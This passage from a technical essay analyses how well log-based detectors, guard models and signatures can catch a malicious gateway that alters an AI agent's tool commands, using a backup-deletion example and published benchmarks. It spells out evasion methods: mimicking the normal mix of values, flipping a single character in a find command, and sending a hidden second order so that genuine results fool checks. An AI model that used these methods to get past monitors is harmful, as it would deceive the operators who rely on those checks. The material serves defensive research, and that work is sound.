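where TV is the total variation distance:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σₓ |*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)|

The distance is 0 when tampered and untampered sessions produce each log equally often, and 1 when no log could come from both. The inequality holds because the best possible set contains exactly the logs that are more likely under tampering. Their total excess probability is half of the total absolute difference, since the other logs have an equal shortfall.

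For the agent's log in the backup attack, the distance is zero, so a detector that flags 5% of normal sessions will also flag 5% of tampered ones. More training data, better labels or a larger model can't change that, because the bound covers every set of logs a detector could flag. Processing the log first, for example by summarizing it, doesn't help either, because it can't create differences that weren't in the log.

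### When a harmful command is also an ordinary one

For the executor's log, the distance depends on what the executor normally receives. Suppose a hosting company runs the clean-up agent for many customers, who choose how long to keep their backups. In past logs, 50% of orders had a limit of 90 days, 30% had 30 days and 20% had 9 days. The gateway changes every order it attacks to 9. Looking only at the limits, the distance is

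½(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8) = 0.8

A detector can reach this by flagging every nine-day order, which gives 100% recall and a 20% false positive rate.

The company would probably want far fewer false alarms. To reach a false positive rate of 1%, the detector has to ignore 95% of nine-day orders, chosen at random because they all look alike. Recall then falls to 5%, although the bound alone would allow 81%. At low false positive rates, it is more useful to compare how often a log occurs under tampering with how often it occurs normally. Here, a nine-day order is five times as common under tampering, so recall can be at most five times the false positive rate.

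If only one order in 1,000 normally had a nine-day limit, the same rule would catch every attack with a false positive rate of 0.1%. But an attacker who knew the usual mix of limits could choose false limits in the same proportions. The distance between the two sets of limits would then be zero, even though many customers would lose backups they had asked to keep.

A detector could do better if it also read the customer's name and learned how long each customer usually keeps backups. It would then flag a nine-day limit for a customer who has always kept backups for 90 days, but it would also flag every customer who really did change the setting. As with mimicry attacks on older intrusion detectors, the attacker needs only a harmful command that is normal in its context.

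### Comparing the two logs

Someone who has both the agent's log and the executor's log can check whether each command in one equals its counterpart in the other. All the entries match in an untampered session and at least one differs if a command was changed, so the distance is 1, and an equality test has 100% recall and no false positives. The test works just as well on a command nobody has issued before. It also catches a payment order that the gateway sent twice, because the executor's log then has an entry with no counterpart.

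The test assumes that only tampering changes a command on its way. But software may reorder fields or fill in default values, so the test has to compare the parsed contents instead of the raw text. Some gateways also rewrite requests for legitimate reasons. Their owners would need to state those changes in advance so that the test can apply them to the agent's log entry before comparing.

Both logs also have to reach the person comparing them without passing through the gateway, which could falsify the server's log as easily as a list of files. Comparing the logs after the server has acted will reveal the deletion but not prevent it. To prevent it, the server would have to wait for confirmation before acting.

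Researchers have rarely recorded what agents do from both inside and outside the agent's software. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, compare 16 studies of how to record agents' actions. Most of the methods collect information from inside the software, while a smaller group observe the agent from outside, for example at a gateway or in the operating system. Wang and colleagues name only two that do both, one of which is Agent-Sentry, which intercepts tool calls before they run. Even a combined record won't reveal a changed command if the outside observer sits between the agent and the malicious gateway, because it sees the command before it is changed. Wang and colleagues also point out that later analysis can't recover evidence that nobody logged.

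### Building a test from altered sessions

Several researchers have trained detectors on records of AI agents' tool calls. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) has the test closest to the backup attack, because it reports detection separately for changed commands and changed results.

Most of the data for Zavrak's detector comes from *RAS-Eval*, a benchmark by Fu, Yuan and Wang (2025). They wrote 80 tasks for agents that use tools such as calendars, databases and web search. Their software attacks a task by replacing a tool's arguments, its output or both with prepared values. They wrote 58 sets of these values for 29 tools and combined them to make 3,802 attacks. Zavrak trained and tested the detector on 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones.

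The detector represents each session as a graph, with a node for each tool call. Links join consecutive calls, as well as calls where the arguments seem to reuse text from an earlier result. Zavrak compared two ways of describing each node:

- Metadata, which consists of the tool's name, the length of the result, and a number calculated from the arguments that doesn't reflect their meaning.
- Content, which consists of sentence embeddings of the arguments and the result. An embedding is a list of numbers, 384 in this case, that a language model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

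A graph neural network called GraphSAGE had an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata alone, not far above chance, and 0.917 with content. One would expect this gap if most attacks change the content of calls but not their order. Simpler methods did even better. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and ignored the links between calls, reached 0.975 with content, so the graph added little.

These detectors learned from labelled examples of attacks and normal sessions. Zavrak also tried training detectors on normal sessions first and then adding labels, but this gave no reliable advantage. With labels for only 1% of the RAS-Eval sessions, both approaches had an AUROC below 0.6.

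### Testing on unfamiliar tasks

A detector can score well by recognising the task instead of the attack. If sessions from the same task appear in both training and testing, the detector may learn that a certain combination of tools usually comes with the label "attacked". Zavrak measured this by splitting the data in two ways. The random split allowed the same tasks to appear in both training and testing. The task-disjoint split used 70% of tasks for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training, and 20% for testing.

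| Features | AUROC, random split | AUROC, task-disjoint split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

These figures are for another graph neural network, GAT. With metadata, most of its apparent skill disappeared when the tasks were new.

The way RAS-Eval generates attacks probably explains much of this. A task with *n* tools has 2*n* places to insert a false value, one in each tool's arguments and one in its output, so there are up to 2²ⁿ − 1 combinations. A task with one tool can have 3 attacks, and a task with three can have 63. The average task has fewer than eight normal sessions, so a detector that recognised a three-tool task could label the session "attacked" and usually be right. A task-disjoint split prevents the detector from relying on memorised tasks, but it could still learn that longer tasks are more often labelled "attacked".

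The same arithmetic explains why the software changed both commands and results in most of the attacked sessions (81.9%). Of the 63 combinations for a three-tool task, 49 (78%) include at least one command and at least one result, regardless of what real attackers do. Zavrak nevertheless cites the 81.9% share as evidence that combined manipulation is the most common kind in practice.

### Changed commands were the hardest to catch

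Zavrak reports GraphSAGE's recall for each kind of attack when it uses content features on unfamiliar tasks. The confidence intervals below follow from the number of sessions.

| What the software changed | Test sessions | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commands and results | 527 | 0.869 | 0.84–0.90 |
| Results only | 77 | 0.818 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Commands only | 57 | 0.368 | 0.26–0.50 |

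The detector caught 21 of the 57 sessions in which only commands had changed. Its input included the changed arguments, but replacing one file path or document number with another, the same kind of edit as changing 90 to 9, barely alters the embedding. Zavrak suggests the difference falls within normal variation.

These recalls come from a single run in which the detector caught about 82% of all attacks, above its average of 77% over three runs. The intervals are too narrow because they treat the sessions as independent, when all of them came from about 16 tasks and a small stock of prepared values. XGBoost might catch more of the changed commands, but there is no similar breakdown of its recall. Over all attacks, its recall was 92.7%, with a false positive rate of 7.1%.

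The higher figure of 0.869 may be little evidence that a detector would catch the backup attack. Fu, Yuan and Wang prepared the same false content for a tool whatever the task, so a false result didn't have to fit the agent's order. A gateway that worked this way would answer "50 files deleted" to every order. A detector can flag such an answer because the answer doesn't fit the session or because the same answer was in its training data. A task-disjoint split doesn't keep repeated answers out of the training data, since different tasks can use the same tool and therefore the same false values. In the backup attack, by contrast, the gateway returns exactly what the original order would have produced.

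The logs of the sessions with both kinds of change include changed commands as well as false results, though the two may belong to different calls. Neither log in the backup attack would contain both. For a single log to contain both, the attacker would have to alter the command before the client recorded it and also falsify the result, for example by controlling a model router and a tool server.

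The command-only figure is therefore the best available guide to how well a detector that reads the executor's log would perform. The bound applies to a detector that reads the agent's log. GraphSAGE's average false positive rate was 0.107, so its expected recall is also 0.107 if the logs of tampered and normal sessions are identical.

Even the recall of 0.368 may be too optimistic. All the attacks were on one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the normal sessions came from eight, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise that model's writing style. Zavrak checked that the metadata didn't reveal which model was running but couldn't rule this out for the content. The detector also reads only the first 512 characters of each text, so it would miss a change near the end of a long script.

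### Learning only from normal sessions

A company that has never caught an attack has no labelled examples of attacks to train a detector on. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that trains only on normal sessions and flags any session unlike them. It is designed to miss as few abnormal sessions as possible while keeping false positives below a chosen limit.

Skynet also turns each session into a graph, with nodes for planning steps, tool calls and messages between agents. Its training has three stages:

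1. The software makes altered copies of each normal graph. Some have harmless changes, such as two independent steps in the opposite order. Others break one rule of normal work, for example by giving a step to an agent with the wrong role, taking data from an unusual source, removing a hand-off or extending a series of retries.
2. Two neural networks learn to give the original and its harmless copies similar lists of numbers, and to give the rule-breaking copies different ones. One network reads what each step was, and the other reads how the steps connect.
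3. The software sorts the normal sessions into 150 clusters, which it treats as 150 modes of normal behaviour.

The score of a new session *G* is its squared distance from the nearest cluster centre:

*S*(*G*) = minₖ ‖*z*(*G*) − *c*ₖ‖²

Here *z*(*G*) is the combined output of the two networks, and *c*ₖ is the centre of cluster *k*. Skynet flags a session if its score is above a threshold that nearly all normal training sessions fall below. Using many clusters helps because agents have many normal ways of working. With only one cluster, recall fell by about a third.

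The normal sessions came from ETO, a collection of agents' attempts at household tasks, science experiments and online shopping in simulated environments. Zhang and colleagues trained on 4,494 of them and kept 562 for testing. The abnormal sessions came from three other datasets and included both attacks and accidental failures.

| Source of abnormal sessions | Sessions | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
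| Agent-SafetyBench | 111 | 100% |
| AgentErrorBench | 200 | 100% |
| ATBench | 497 | 82.7% |
| All three combined | 808 | 89.4% |

The false positive rate was 0.89% (5 of 562 normal test sessions), with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 2.1%. Skynet can also recalculate its score after every step, usually within about a tenth of a second, so it could interrupt a session that was going wrong. Zavrak's detector classifies a session only after the session ends.

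Zhang and colleagues assume that the records of what happened are trustworthy. In their threat model, an attacker can mislead agents or misuse their tools but can't tamper with the measurements. For records from outside the organisation, they assume the other party can prove them genuine. A gateway that falsifies results breaks this assumption, so Skynet's recall is not evidence of how it would perform on a falsified log.

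Skynet would have trouble with the backup attack even if it read the executor's true log. For each step, its first network takes as input the agent's role, the kind of action, the tool and whether the step succeeded, but not the arguments. An order to delete backups older than 9 days matches one for 90 days on all four, so both would produce the same graph and the same score. The early system-call detectors didn't use arguments either. Skynet might still detect the attack if the deletion caused errors or unusual steps later in the session.

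Its weaker results follow a similar pattern. On ATBench, it found most of the overt attacks but did worse on prompt injection hidden in what the agent read. Zhang and colleagues say these sessions closely resemble normal ones, and recommend also checking the content.

### Normal and abnormal sessions from different datasets

Skynet's test may overstate its recall, because every normal session came from ETO and every abnormal one came from somewhere else. A detector that had learned only to recognise ETO sessions would score well even if it couldn't recognise an attack.

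Zhang and colleagues say that using independently published datasets is a strength, because nobody could have designed the abnormal sessions to suit their detector. As a precaution, they also removed raw text and adjusted for graph size in the graph-based detectors they compared it with. But the datasets could still differ in which tools the agents used or how the software recorded a step. Some of the older, general-purpose graph detectors found 98% or more of the abnormal sessions in Agent-SafetyBench, with false positive rates of about 2% to 6%. That could mean the attacks were obvious, or that the datasets were easy to tell apart.

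A fairer test would include normal sessions from the same source as the abnormal ones. ATBench has 503 safe sessions and 497 unsafe ones, but the published test used only the unsafe ones. If Skynet also flagged most of the safe sessions, its 82.7% recall would mainly reflect the difference between ATBench and ETO.

Zavrak did use both halves of ATBench. The best classifier had an AUROC of 0.784, with a recall of 61% and a false positive rate of 21%, even though it had trained on labelled attacks from the same dataset. Skynet appeared to do far better without ever having seen an ATBench session. This is a good reason to suspect that Skynet's score is inflated, though it isn't proof, because the methods are different.

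Mixing data sources can raise a detector's score. When Zavrak added 832 normal sessions from another dataset to RAS-Eval and ATBench, GraphSAGE's AUROC on the combined set was 0.971, higher than on either original dataset. Zavrak warns that the detector may have exploited differences between the sources, and doesn't treat the score as evidence that extra normal sessions improve detection.

### Rules learned from one agent's work

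An agent with a narrow job is easier to model than agents in general. TraceAegis (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) is a detector built for such agents. It learns which tools usually follow which, and under what conditions. It divides past sessions into short sequences of calls, and a language model writes a rule for each kind of sequence, for example that knee or arm pain leads to a referral to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new session if it contains an unfamiliar sequence or breaks the rule for a familiar one.

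Unlike Skynet, TraceAegis reads the arguments, so it can find a changed command that conflicts with other information in the same session. For example, if a patient reports foot pain and the agent requests an appointment with an ear, nose and throat specialist, the log contains both facts. A similar conflict could appear in the backup example if the agent had earlier read a policy requiring 90 days of backups and the executor's log included that step.

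Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two simulated agents, one directing patients to hospital departments and one handling a car maker's purchase requests. Each agent had 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Using the DeepSeek-V3 model, TraceAegis flagged 289 of the abnormal hospital sessions and 280 of the abnormal purchasing sessions. Its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 3% of the normal hospital sessions and about 7% of the normal purchasing sessions. In the hospital test, it caught 148 of the 150 cases in which the calls came in a familiar order but their contents didn't fit together.

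In a separate exercise, testers at a technology company attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis found 132 of the 140 abnormal sequences they created. In one, they swapped the last two steps and replaced a web address with a script that opened an outside connection. The paper gives no false positive rate for this exercise.

In the Skynet comparison, TraceAegis flagged 96.4% of the sessions in Agent-SafetyBench and 94.5% of those in AgentErrorBench, but only 34.6% of those in ATBench. Its false positive rate was 3.4%. The drop on ATBench suggests that rules learned from some agents' habits may be of little use for others, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to TraceAegis. TraceAegis was built for full tool inputs and outputs, but Zhang and colleagues gave every detector the workflow graphs they had designed for Skynet. It was also built for an agent with a settled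 routine, and ATBench has over 2,000 tools in 1,000 sessions.

Other trained detectors have also done badly on attacks unlike those they learned from. A later version of *RAS-Eval* tested AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, two models trained to block unsafe tool calls, against prompt injection, misleading tool descriptions and malicious code hidden in tools. The attacks succeeded against an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro 93.8% of the time without a defence, 93.4% with AgentDoG and 94.1% with ShieldAgent. *RAS-Eval* attributes the poor results to both models being fairly small and trained on a limited range of examples.

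TraceAegis takes its records from a gateway, and Zavrak proposes running the other detector alongside one. A gateway is convenient because it handles all the messages and the detector needs no access to the agent's internal state. But if the gateway is tampering with commands, the attacker can give the detector a record that looks normal. A second, honest gateway would record the changed command only if it sat between the malicious gateway and the server. If it sat between the agent and the malicious gateway, it would record the same messages as the agent.

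### Ten tampered sessions among 10,000

Suppose the earlier example's 10,000 sessions, 10 of them tampered, are one day's work for a company's agents. With GraphSAGE's recall on changed commands, 0.368, and its average false positive rate, 0.107, the company gets on an average day

10 × 0.368 ≈ 4 correct alarms
9,990 × 0.107 ≈ 1,069 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 290 is correct. If each alarm took five minutes to investigate, the company would need 89 hours of work a day to find four tampered sessions, and it would miss the other six. The detector is better than random selection, which would find about one tampered session if the company investigated the same number.

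The other published results give better figures, if one assumes that they apply to this attack.

| Detector and test | Recall | False positive rate | Correct alarms a day | False alarms a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphSAGE, commands only | 36.8% | 10.7% | 4 | 1,069 |
| GraphSAGE, commands and results | 86.9% | 10.7% | 9 | 1,069 |
| XGBoost, all RAS-Eval attacks | 92.7% | 7.1% | 9 | 709 |
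| Skynet, combined test | 89.4% | 0.89% | 9 | 89 |

Even with Skynet's figures, most alarms would be false if abnormal sessions were rare. Over 99% of alarms in its combined test were correct, but that was because 59% of the test sessions were abnormal.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.04%, nearly 300 times lower than GraphSAGE's, for half of the alarms to be correct with recall still at 0.368. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, the company would need roughly 8,000 normal sessions without a false alarm, and RAS-Eval supplied 605.

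## Where does the comparison with industrial plants fail?

Control engineers can detect a false reading when they can calculate what it should have been. The result of an AI agent's command is sometimes just as easy to calculate, but nobody can calculate which command the agent should issue next. The comparison is more accurate in other respects, and a few of the differences help the defender.

### Matching the parts

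| Industrial plant | Backup example | Where the match holds | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller | Agent | Both choose the next command from what comes back | A controller follows a known formula |
| Actuator | Backup server | Both carry out whatever valid command arrives | One tool call can do all the damage at once |
| Sensor | The result, "12 files deleted" | Both supply the evidence for the next decision | The server that acted also writes the result |
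| Plant model | A list of the backups and their ages | Both predict what a given command will do | Neither the list nor anything else predicts the agent's next command |
| Operator | Owner of the backups | Both rely on what the system reports | The owner may read only the agent's summary, afterwards |

Other papers draw parts of this comparison. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes an agent as a control loop, with the software around the model as the controller because it decides what feedback the model receives. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) groups false sensor signals with tampered tool results as attacks at the boundary between an agent and its surroundings.

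The comparison holds almost exactly when an agent operates a machine. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that an attacker can alter a valid command before it reaches the machine's controller, or falsify the measurements that come back. Methods for checking a plant's readings therefore also apply to the machine, whether a person or an AI model chose the command.

The comparison with a plant's sensors is weaker for most software tools. A flow meter measures the flow whether or not the valve moved, but a count of deleted files usually comes from the program that does the deleting, and often there is no second reading to compare it with.

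A tampered tool call can also do damage faster. Stuxnet needed up to two hours to raise the pressure in a cascade, and a watermark on a plant's commands may need 100 time steps to reveal a replay. The gateway in the backup example can delete 93 files with one order.

### A plant's commands are predictable

The control software described earlier calculates each command from the readings by a fixed formula, so anyone who has both can repeat the calculation and notice a command that doesn't match the result.

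Industrial commands can be predictable even without a formula. Goldenberg and Wool (2013), in *Accurate modeling of Modbus/TCP for intrusion detection in SCADA systems*, recorded traffic in the system that controls Tel Aviv University's electricity supply. An operators' computer sent one controller the same three queries, in the same order, every 30 milliseconds for hours. The researchers' software learned each controller's cycle from about 100 messages and flagged any message out of place. For five of the seven controllers, it raised no false alarms in 111 hours.

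The model covers the type of each message, the memory address in a query and the amount of data, but not the data itself, so it would miss false readings in otherwise ordinary replies. It did flag real anomalies when technicians were troubleshooting the system. New activity was unusual enough in that plant to justify an alarm, but it may be routine for a general-purpose agent.

### Predicting an agent's next call

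The closest equivalent to a plant model for agents comes from research on making agents faster. Agents often wait for their tools, so researchers have built software that guesses an agent's next action and prepares for it early. *Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an early result can be reused only if both the tool's name and its arguments match the agent's real call. The paper's measurements therefore indicate how well a detector could predict an agent's commands.

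The predictors differ between studies. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (*Speculative Actions*, 2025) used faster general-purpose models. Li, Ye and colleagues (*Speculate with Memory*, 2026) gave a small model records of past sessions. Ji and colleagues trained the agent's own model to predict itself, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*LEAP*, 2026) trained a small model on the agent's past actions.

| Study | Predictor | Next actions predicted |
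| --- | --- | --- |
| Ye and colleagues | Faster general-purpose models | Up to 55% |
| Li and colleagues | Small model with records of past sessions | 17–28% |
| Ji and colleagues | The agent's own model, after training | 61% and 66% |
| Xu and colleagues | Small model trained on the agent's actions | 64–75% |

The tasks differ, so the table doesn't rank the methods. But even a method whose predictions matched 75% of calls would make a poor detector. If it flagged every call that differed from its prediction, it would flag a quarter of untampered calls and, if errors were independent, 94% of untampered ten-call sessions.

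The agent's own variability would limit even a better predictor. When Xu and colleagues reran the same model from the same point in a session, it chose the same action about 97% of the time on two planning benchmarks, but only 65% on a customer-service benchmark. Even at 97%, about a quarter of ten-call sessions would contain at least one mismatch.

Predictions also get worse on unfamiliar work. On one planning benchmark, the small model matched 82% of actions in tasks whose sequence of actions had appeared in its training data, and 65% in other tasks. When it was trained on one of the two planning benchmarks and tested on the other, it matched only 23% or 30%, depending on which one it was trained on.

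Arguments are the hardest part of a tool call to predict, and they are what the gateway changes in the backup example. In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) had a model name its next call before reasoning about it. Across five benchmarks, the tool's name was right 75% to nearly 100% of the time, but the exact arguments were right only 8% to 84% of the time. On the benchmark with the 8% figure, the arguments were right 97.5% of the time once the model had finished reasoning. But a defender who has the complete reasoning will usually also have the command, and can compare it directly.

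A detector could accept near matches to reduce false alarms. This is reasonable in a plant, where opening a valve slightly wider lets through slightly more water, and an attacker who has to keep discrepancies small can often do only slow or limited harm. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* summarises a proposal by Urbina and colleagues to compare detectors by the damage an attacker can still do without raising an alarm.

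The number of characters changed in a tool call doesn't predict the damage. On a Unix server, an agent might delete old backups with the program find, where "-mtime +90" selects files more than 90 days old and "-mtime -90" selects files less than 90 days old. If an attacker changed the plus to a minus, the server would delete the newest backups and keep the oldest. A detector that tolerated small differences in the text would probably miss this change.

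### The same task, done differently each time

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 tasks, ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences between runs came from the models. The models called tools in a fairly stable order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The arguments they passed to the tools varied more, with a similarity of 0.69.

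The argument score compares two runs step by step. It divides the number of argument values they share by the number of distinct values across both. If both runs clean up the same folder, one with a limit of 90 days and the other with 91, they share one value out of three, so the score is 0.33.

Arguments varied more when the request was deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The argument score was 0.52 on these tasks and 0.72 on the rest. Yet variation in arguments did not predict failure, as the agents often worded a search differently or wrote a date in another format without affecting the outcome. A detector that flagged unusual arguments would therefore raise many false alarms.

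The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones vary too. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined ten successful runs of one simulated household task by Qwen3.8-27B. Five began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop, but all ten finished with identical actions.

Ma and colleagues also found that agents tended to succeed more often on tasks where they acted consistently. The link was weaker for online shopping, where agents acted very consistently on some tasks that they failed in all ten runs.

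Longer tasks give runs more chances to diverge. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study by Bjarnason and colleagues in which coding agents' runs diverged within the first few percent of their text.

Skynet's 150 modes of normal behaviour were one way to accommodate this variety, but a legitimate new task may fit none of them.

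### Two questions about a command

A defender who can't predict the right command can still check whether the command that ran was the one the agent issued. This requires a trustworthy copy of the agent's command, but the defender doesn't need to know what the agent was trying to do. The check can't show whether the command was right for the task, because that depends on what the owner wanted.

In the backup example, nine days could be a sensible limit, because the owner might keep older copies elsewhere or need to delete customers' data quickly. The table gives every limit in days.

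| Owner wants | Agent orders | Server runs | Did the agent issue this command? | Was it right for the task? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 90 | 9 | 9 | Yes | No |
| 90 | 90 | 9 | No | No |
| 9 | 90 | 9 | No | Yes |

In the last four rows, the server logs the same order for nine days and the same 93 deletions. A nine-day limit could come from an attack or a change of policy, and a detector that judges whether the limit is reasonable can't distinguish between them. Comparing the command the agent issued with the one the server ran shows whether the command was altered. The last row counts as tampering even though the owner gets the desired outcome, because the gateway had no authority to correct the agent.

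### Unaltered commands can still be wrong

If the command the tool received matches the one the agent sent, that proves only that nobody changed it in between. The agent may have misread the request, or a prompt injection may have misled it. An owner who has lost 93 backups may not care whether a gateway changed the command or the agent got it wrong.

Agents make such mistakes even without an attacker. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to request $30 from someone but sends that person $30 instead. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes software that compares an agent's steps with the user's request. In 100 logs with no attack, its researchers confirmed that at least 25 of 394 steps (6.3%) deviated from the request.

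These mistakes could easily outnumber attacks. If 1% of the 10,000 daily sessions in the earlier example contained a mistake, there would be 100 such sessions, compared with 10 that involved tampering. A perfect detector of wrong commands would then raise about ten alarms over mistakes for every alarm over an attack. The owner would want to know about both, but would still have to compare the commands to find out whether the gateway was malicious.

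### Attempts to specify what an agent should do

A program needs a description of the agent's proper behaviour to judge whether a command is right. It can learn one from past sessions, apply rules someone has written, or consult the user's request. Agent-Sentry, mentioned in the last section as a way to record tool calls, mainly learns from past sessions.

Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, start from the idea that most agents have a limited job and do it in recurring ways. For every argument, their software records whether the value came from the user's request, a trusted source such as the user's contacts, or an untrusted one such as an incoming email. Before the agent takes an action with outside effects, the software makes up to three checks:

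1. A classifier scores the call on 17 features, such as which tools came before it and what share of its arguments came from untrusted sources. It allows calls that resemble past legitimate ones, blocks calls that resemble past attacks, and passes on the unclear ones.
2. A list of values from earlier legitimate sessions covers arguments such as recipients and account numbers. The software allows an unclear call if these values are familiar and come from trusted sources.
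3. A language model decides on the remaining calls by comparing them with the user's request.

The researchers built a dataset of 3,299 legitimate sessions and 2,081 successful prompt injections from tasks generated by a language model. In tests on sessions left out of training, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of the legitimate sessions and blocked 96.8% of the attacks. It needed a language model to decide on only 3.1% of actions.

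The system did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers trained it on the generated tasks and tested it on hand-written tasks from two other benchmarks, it allowed only 64.4% of legitimate sessions, though it still blocked 90.9% of attacks. For the shopping agent, it allowed 5 of 11 legitimate sessions.

Sequeira and colleagues give two reasons. The hand-written tasks involved new sequences of tools, and they included requests such as "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill", where the recipient and the amount have to come from a file. A legitimate account number from a file looks much like one an attacker has planted.

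The paper's abstract gives better figures for the hand-written tasks: 95.1% of legitimate sessions allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked. Those figures come from a version that uses rules instead of the classifier, and the researchers tested it on the same sessions they fitted it to. On sessions left out of the fitting, it allowed 87.1% of legitimate sessions and blocked 93.2% of attacks.

Sequeira and colleagues also tested two systems that don't learn from past sessions. Progent checks calls against written policies, and CaMeL derives a plan from the user's request and enforces it. In the table, both versions of Agent-Sentry learned only from the generated tasks.

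| System | Generated tasks: legitimate sessions allowed | Generated tasks: attacks blocked | Hand-written tasks: legitimate sessions allowed | Hand-written tasks: attacks blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-Sentry, classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Agent-Sentry, rules | 89.3% | 95.3% | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Progent | 69.2% | 97.7% | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| CaMeL | Not tested | Not tested | 31.0% | 99.3% |

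Each approach lost some legitimate sessions. Progent's difficulty with the generated tasks shows the limits of a list of permitted values. The same email address was the user's intended recipient in some tasks and the attacker's in others, so a list could not block the attack without also blocking legitimate emails.

Written rules work best when dangerous commands are recognisable in advance. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes software that checks a tool call's arguments against 22 patterns of known attacks and then against policies. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly blocked 6 of 500 normal calls. But the attacks used documented techniques, and the researchers say the software may miss new variants.

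An order to delete backups older than nine days doesn't resemble any of those techniques. The company could add a rule against deleting backups less than 30 days old, which would stop that order whether it came from the owner or an attacker. An attacker who knew the rule could change 90 to 30 instead, and the server would delete 72 backups rather than 12. The rule would limit the damage but wouldn't reveal the tampering, and an owner who wanted a nine-day limit would have to change the rule.

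Checking tool calls against the user's request avoids the need to foresee every case, but requests leave out details. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) uses a profile of the agent's purpose and limits, and acknowledges that requests can be ambiguous, underspecified or only partly in scope. *MetaPermit* (2026) has a language model rate how well the tool and its input match what the user wants. If the user didn't specify an input, the model can accept one that seems reasonable. For a request to "clear out the old backups", it might accept either 9 or 90 as the input.

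The results also depend on the prompt given to the model that does the checking. Agent-Sentry's language model, used alone, allowed 98.0% of legitimate sessions and blocked 95.4% of attacks with a carefully tuned prompt, but 82.0% and 75.5% with an untuned one. *AgentTracer*'s check wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%). Those steps came from 100 sessions, so up to 13% of sessions could have contained a false alarm.

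None of these scores measures protection against a malicious tool gateway. Sequeira and colleagues explicitly assume that results reach the agent unaltered, and exclude attacks on the connection to a tool. In the backup attack, a check on the agent's side of the gateway would approve the 90-day order before the gateway changed it. Sequeira and colleagues also exclude ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to pay "the bill" when there are several.

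The check could run beside the server instead, where it would receive the order for nine days. It would then need to get the user's request by a route that bypasses the gateway. But that route could also carry the agent's original command, and comparing two commands is easier than interpreting a request. Checking against the request would still help catch the agent's own mistakes.

### Differences that help the defender

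Digital commands are easier to check than physical ones. A meter measures a valve's flow with some error, so an engineer has to allow for a margin. The command the agent sends and the command the server receives are both text, so software can compare them exactly after accounting for harmless differences in format. A changed plus sign is as easy to find as a completely different command.

A defender can also often rerun a command or try it first on a copy of the system, whereas an engineer can simulate a centrifuge but can't copy it exactly. Xu and colleagues ran predicted calls in a copy of the agent's environment. The backups' owner could run the agent's command on a copy of the server, find that it deletes 12 files, and compare that with what happens on the real server.

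Tool calls can't always be copied, and repeating one, such as a payment, can do harm. Li and colleagues ran predicted tool calls early only if they were read-only, such as searches and database lookups, because wrongly running a call that changes something could have irreversible effects. Even a search or a stock price lookup may return a different result the second time without any tampering.

Replaying old results is also harder against an agent than against an industrial plant. Ji and colleagues note that calls stored from earlier sessions may come from different requests or an environment that has since changed, and an attacker who replays old results has the same problem. For example, if an agent asks for one customer's invoice and receives another's, the mismatch is in its own log.

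Some industrial protocols lack this protection. In the Modbus protocol that Goldenberg and Wool studied, a reply to a read query contains the values but not the memory address they came from. An attacker can therefore pass off an old reply as the answer to a new query of the same type and length by copying the new query's identifier onto the old reply.

An old result is less likely to fit when the tool returns more detail. Replay worked in the backup example because the server returned the same sentence after every clean-up. If the server had returned the name and date of each deleted file, the result from twelve days earlier would have listed files that no longer existed. The agent's owner could spot the mismatch without any training data by comparing the names with a trustworthy earlier list.

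### The gateway can obtain a genuine result

A more detailed result stops a simple replay, but the gateway can get a fresh one from the server:

1. It forwards the agent's order for 90 days unchanged.
2. The server deletes 12 backups and returns their names, which the gateway passes on to the agent.
3. The gateway sends the server a second order, with a limit of nine days, and keeps the result to itself.

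The server deletes another 81 backups, leaving the owner with nine, as before. This time the agent receives a true and current result that fits its arguments exactly. In Smith's covert attack, the attacker needed an accurate model of the plant to calculate convincing readings, but the gateway can get a convincing result from the real server.

Running the agent's order on a copy of the server would not expose this attack if the owner compared only the reported results, because both results would list the same 12 files. Asking the server to list the remaining backups would expose it, unless the request went through the gateway. In that case, the gateway could save a genuine list after the agent's order but before the second one, and return that list. The server's log would still contain the second order, which the agent never issued.

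## Can signatures show that a command was not changed?

Comparing the agent's log with the server's reveals a changed command only after the server has run it. A digital signature lets the server check for changes before running the command. The intermediary that passes along the command and its signature can't produce a valid signature for a different command.

### Hashes and signatures

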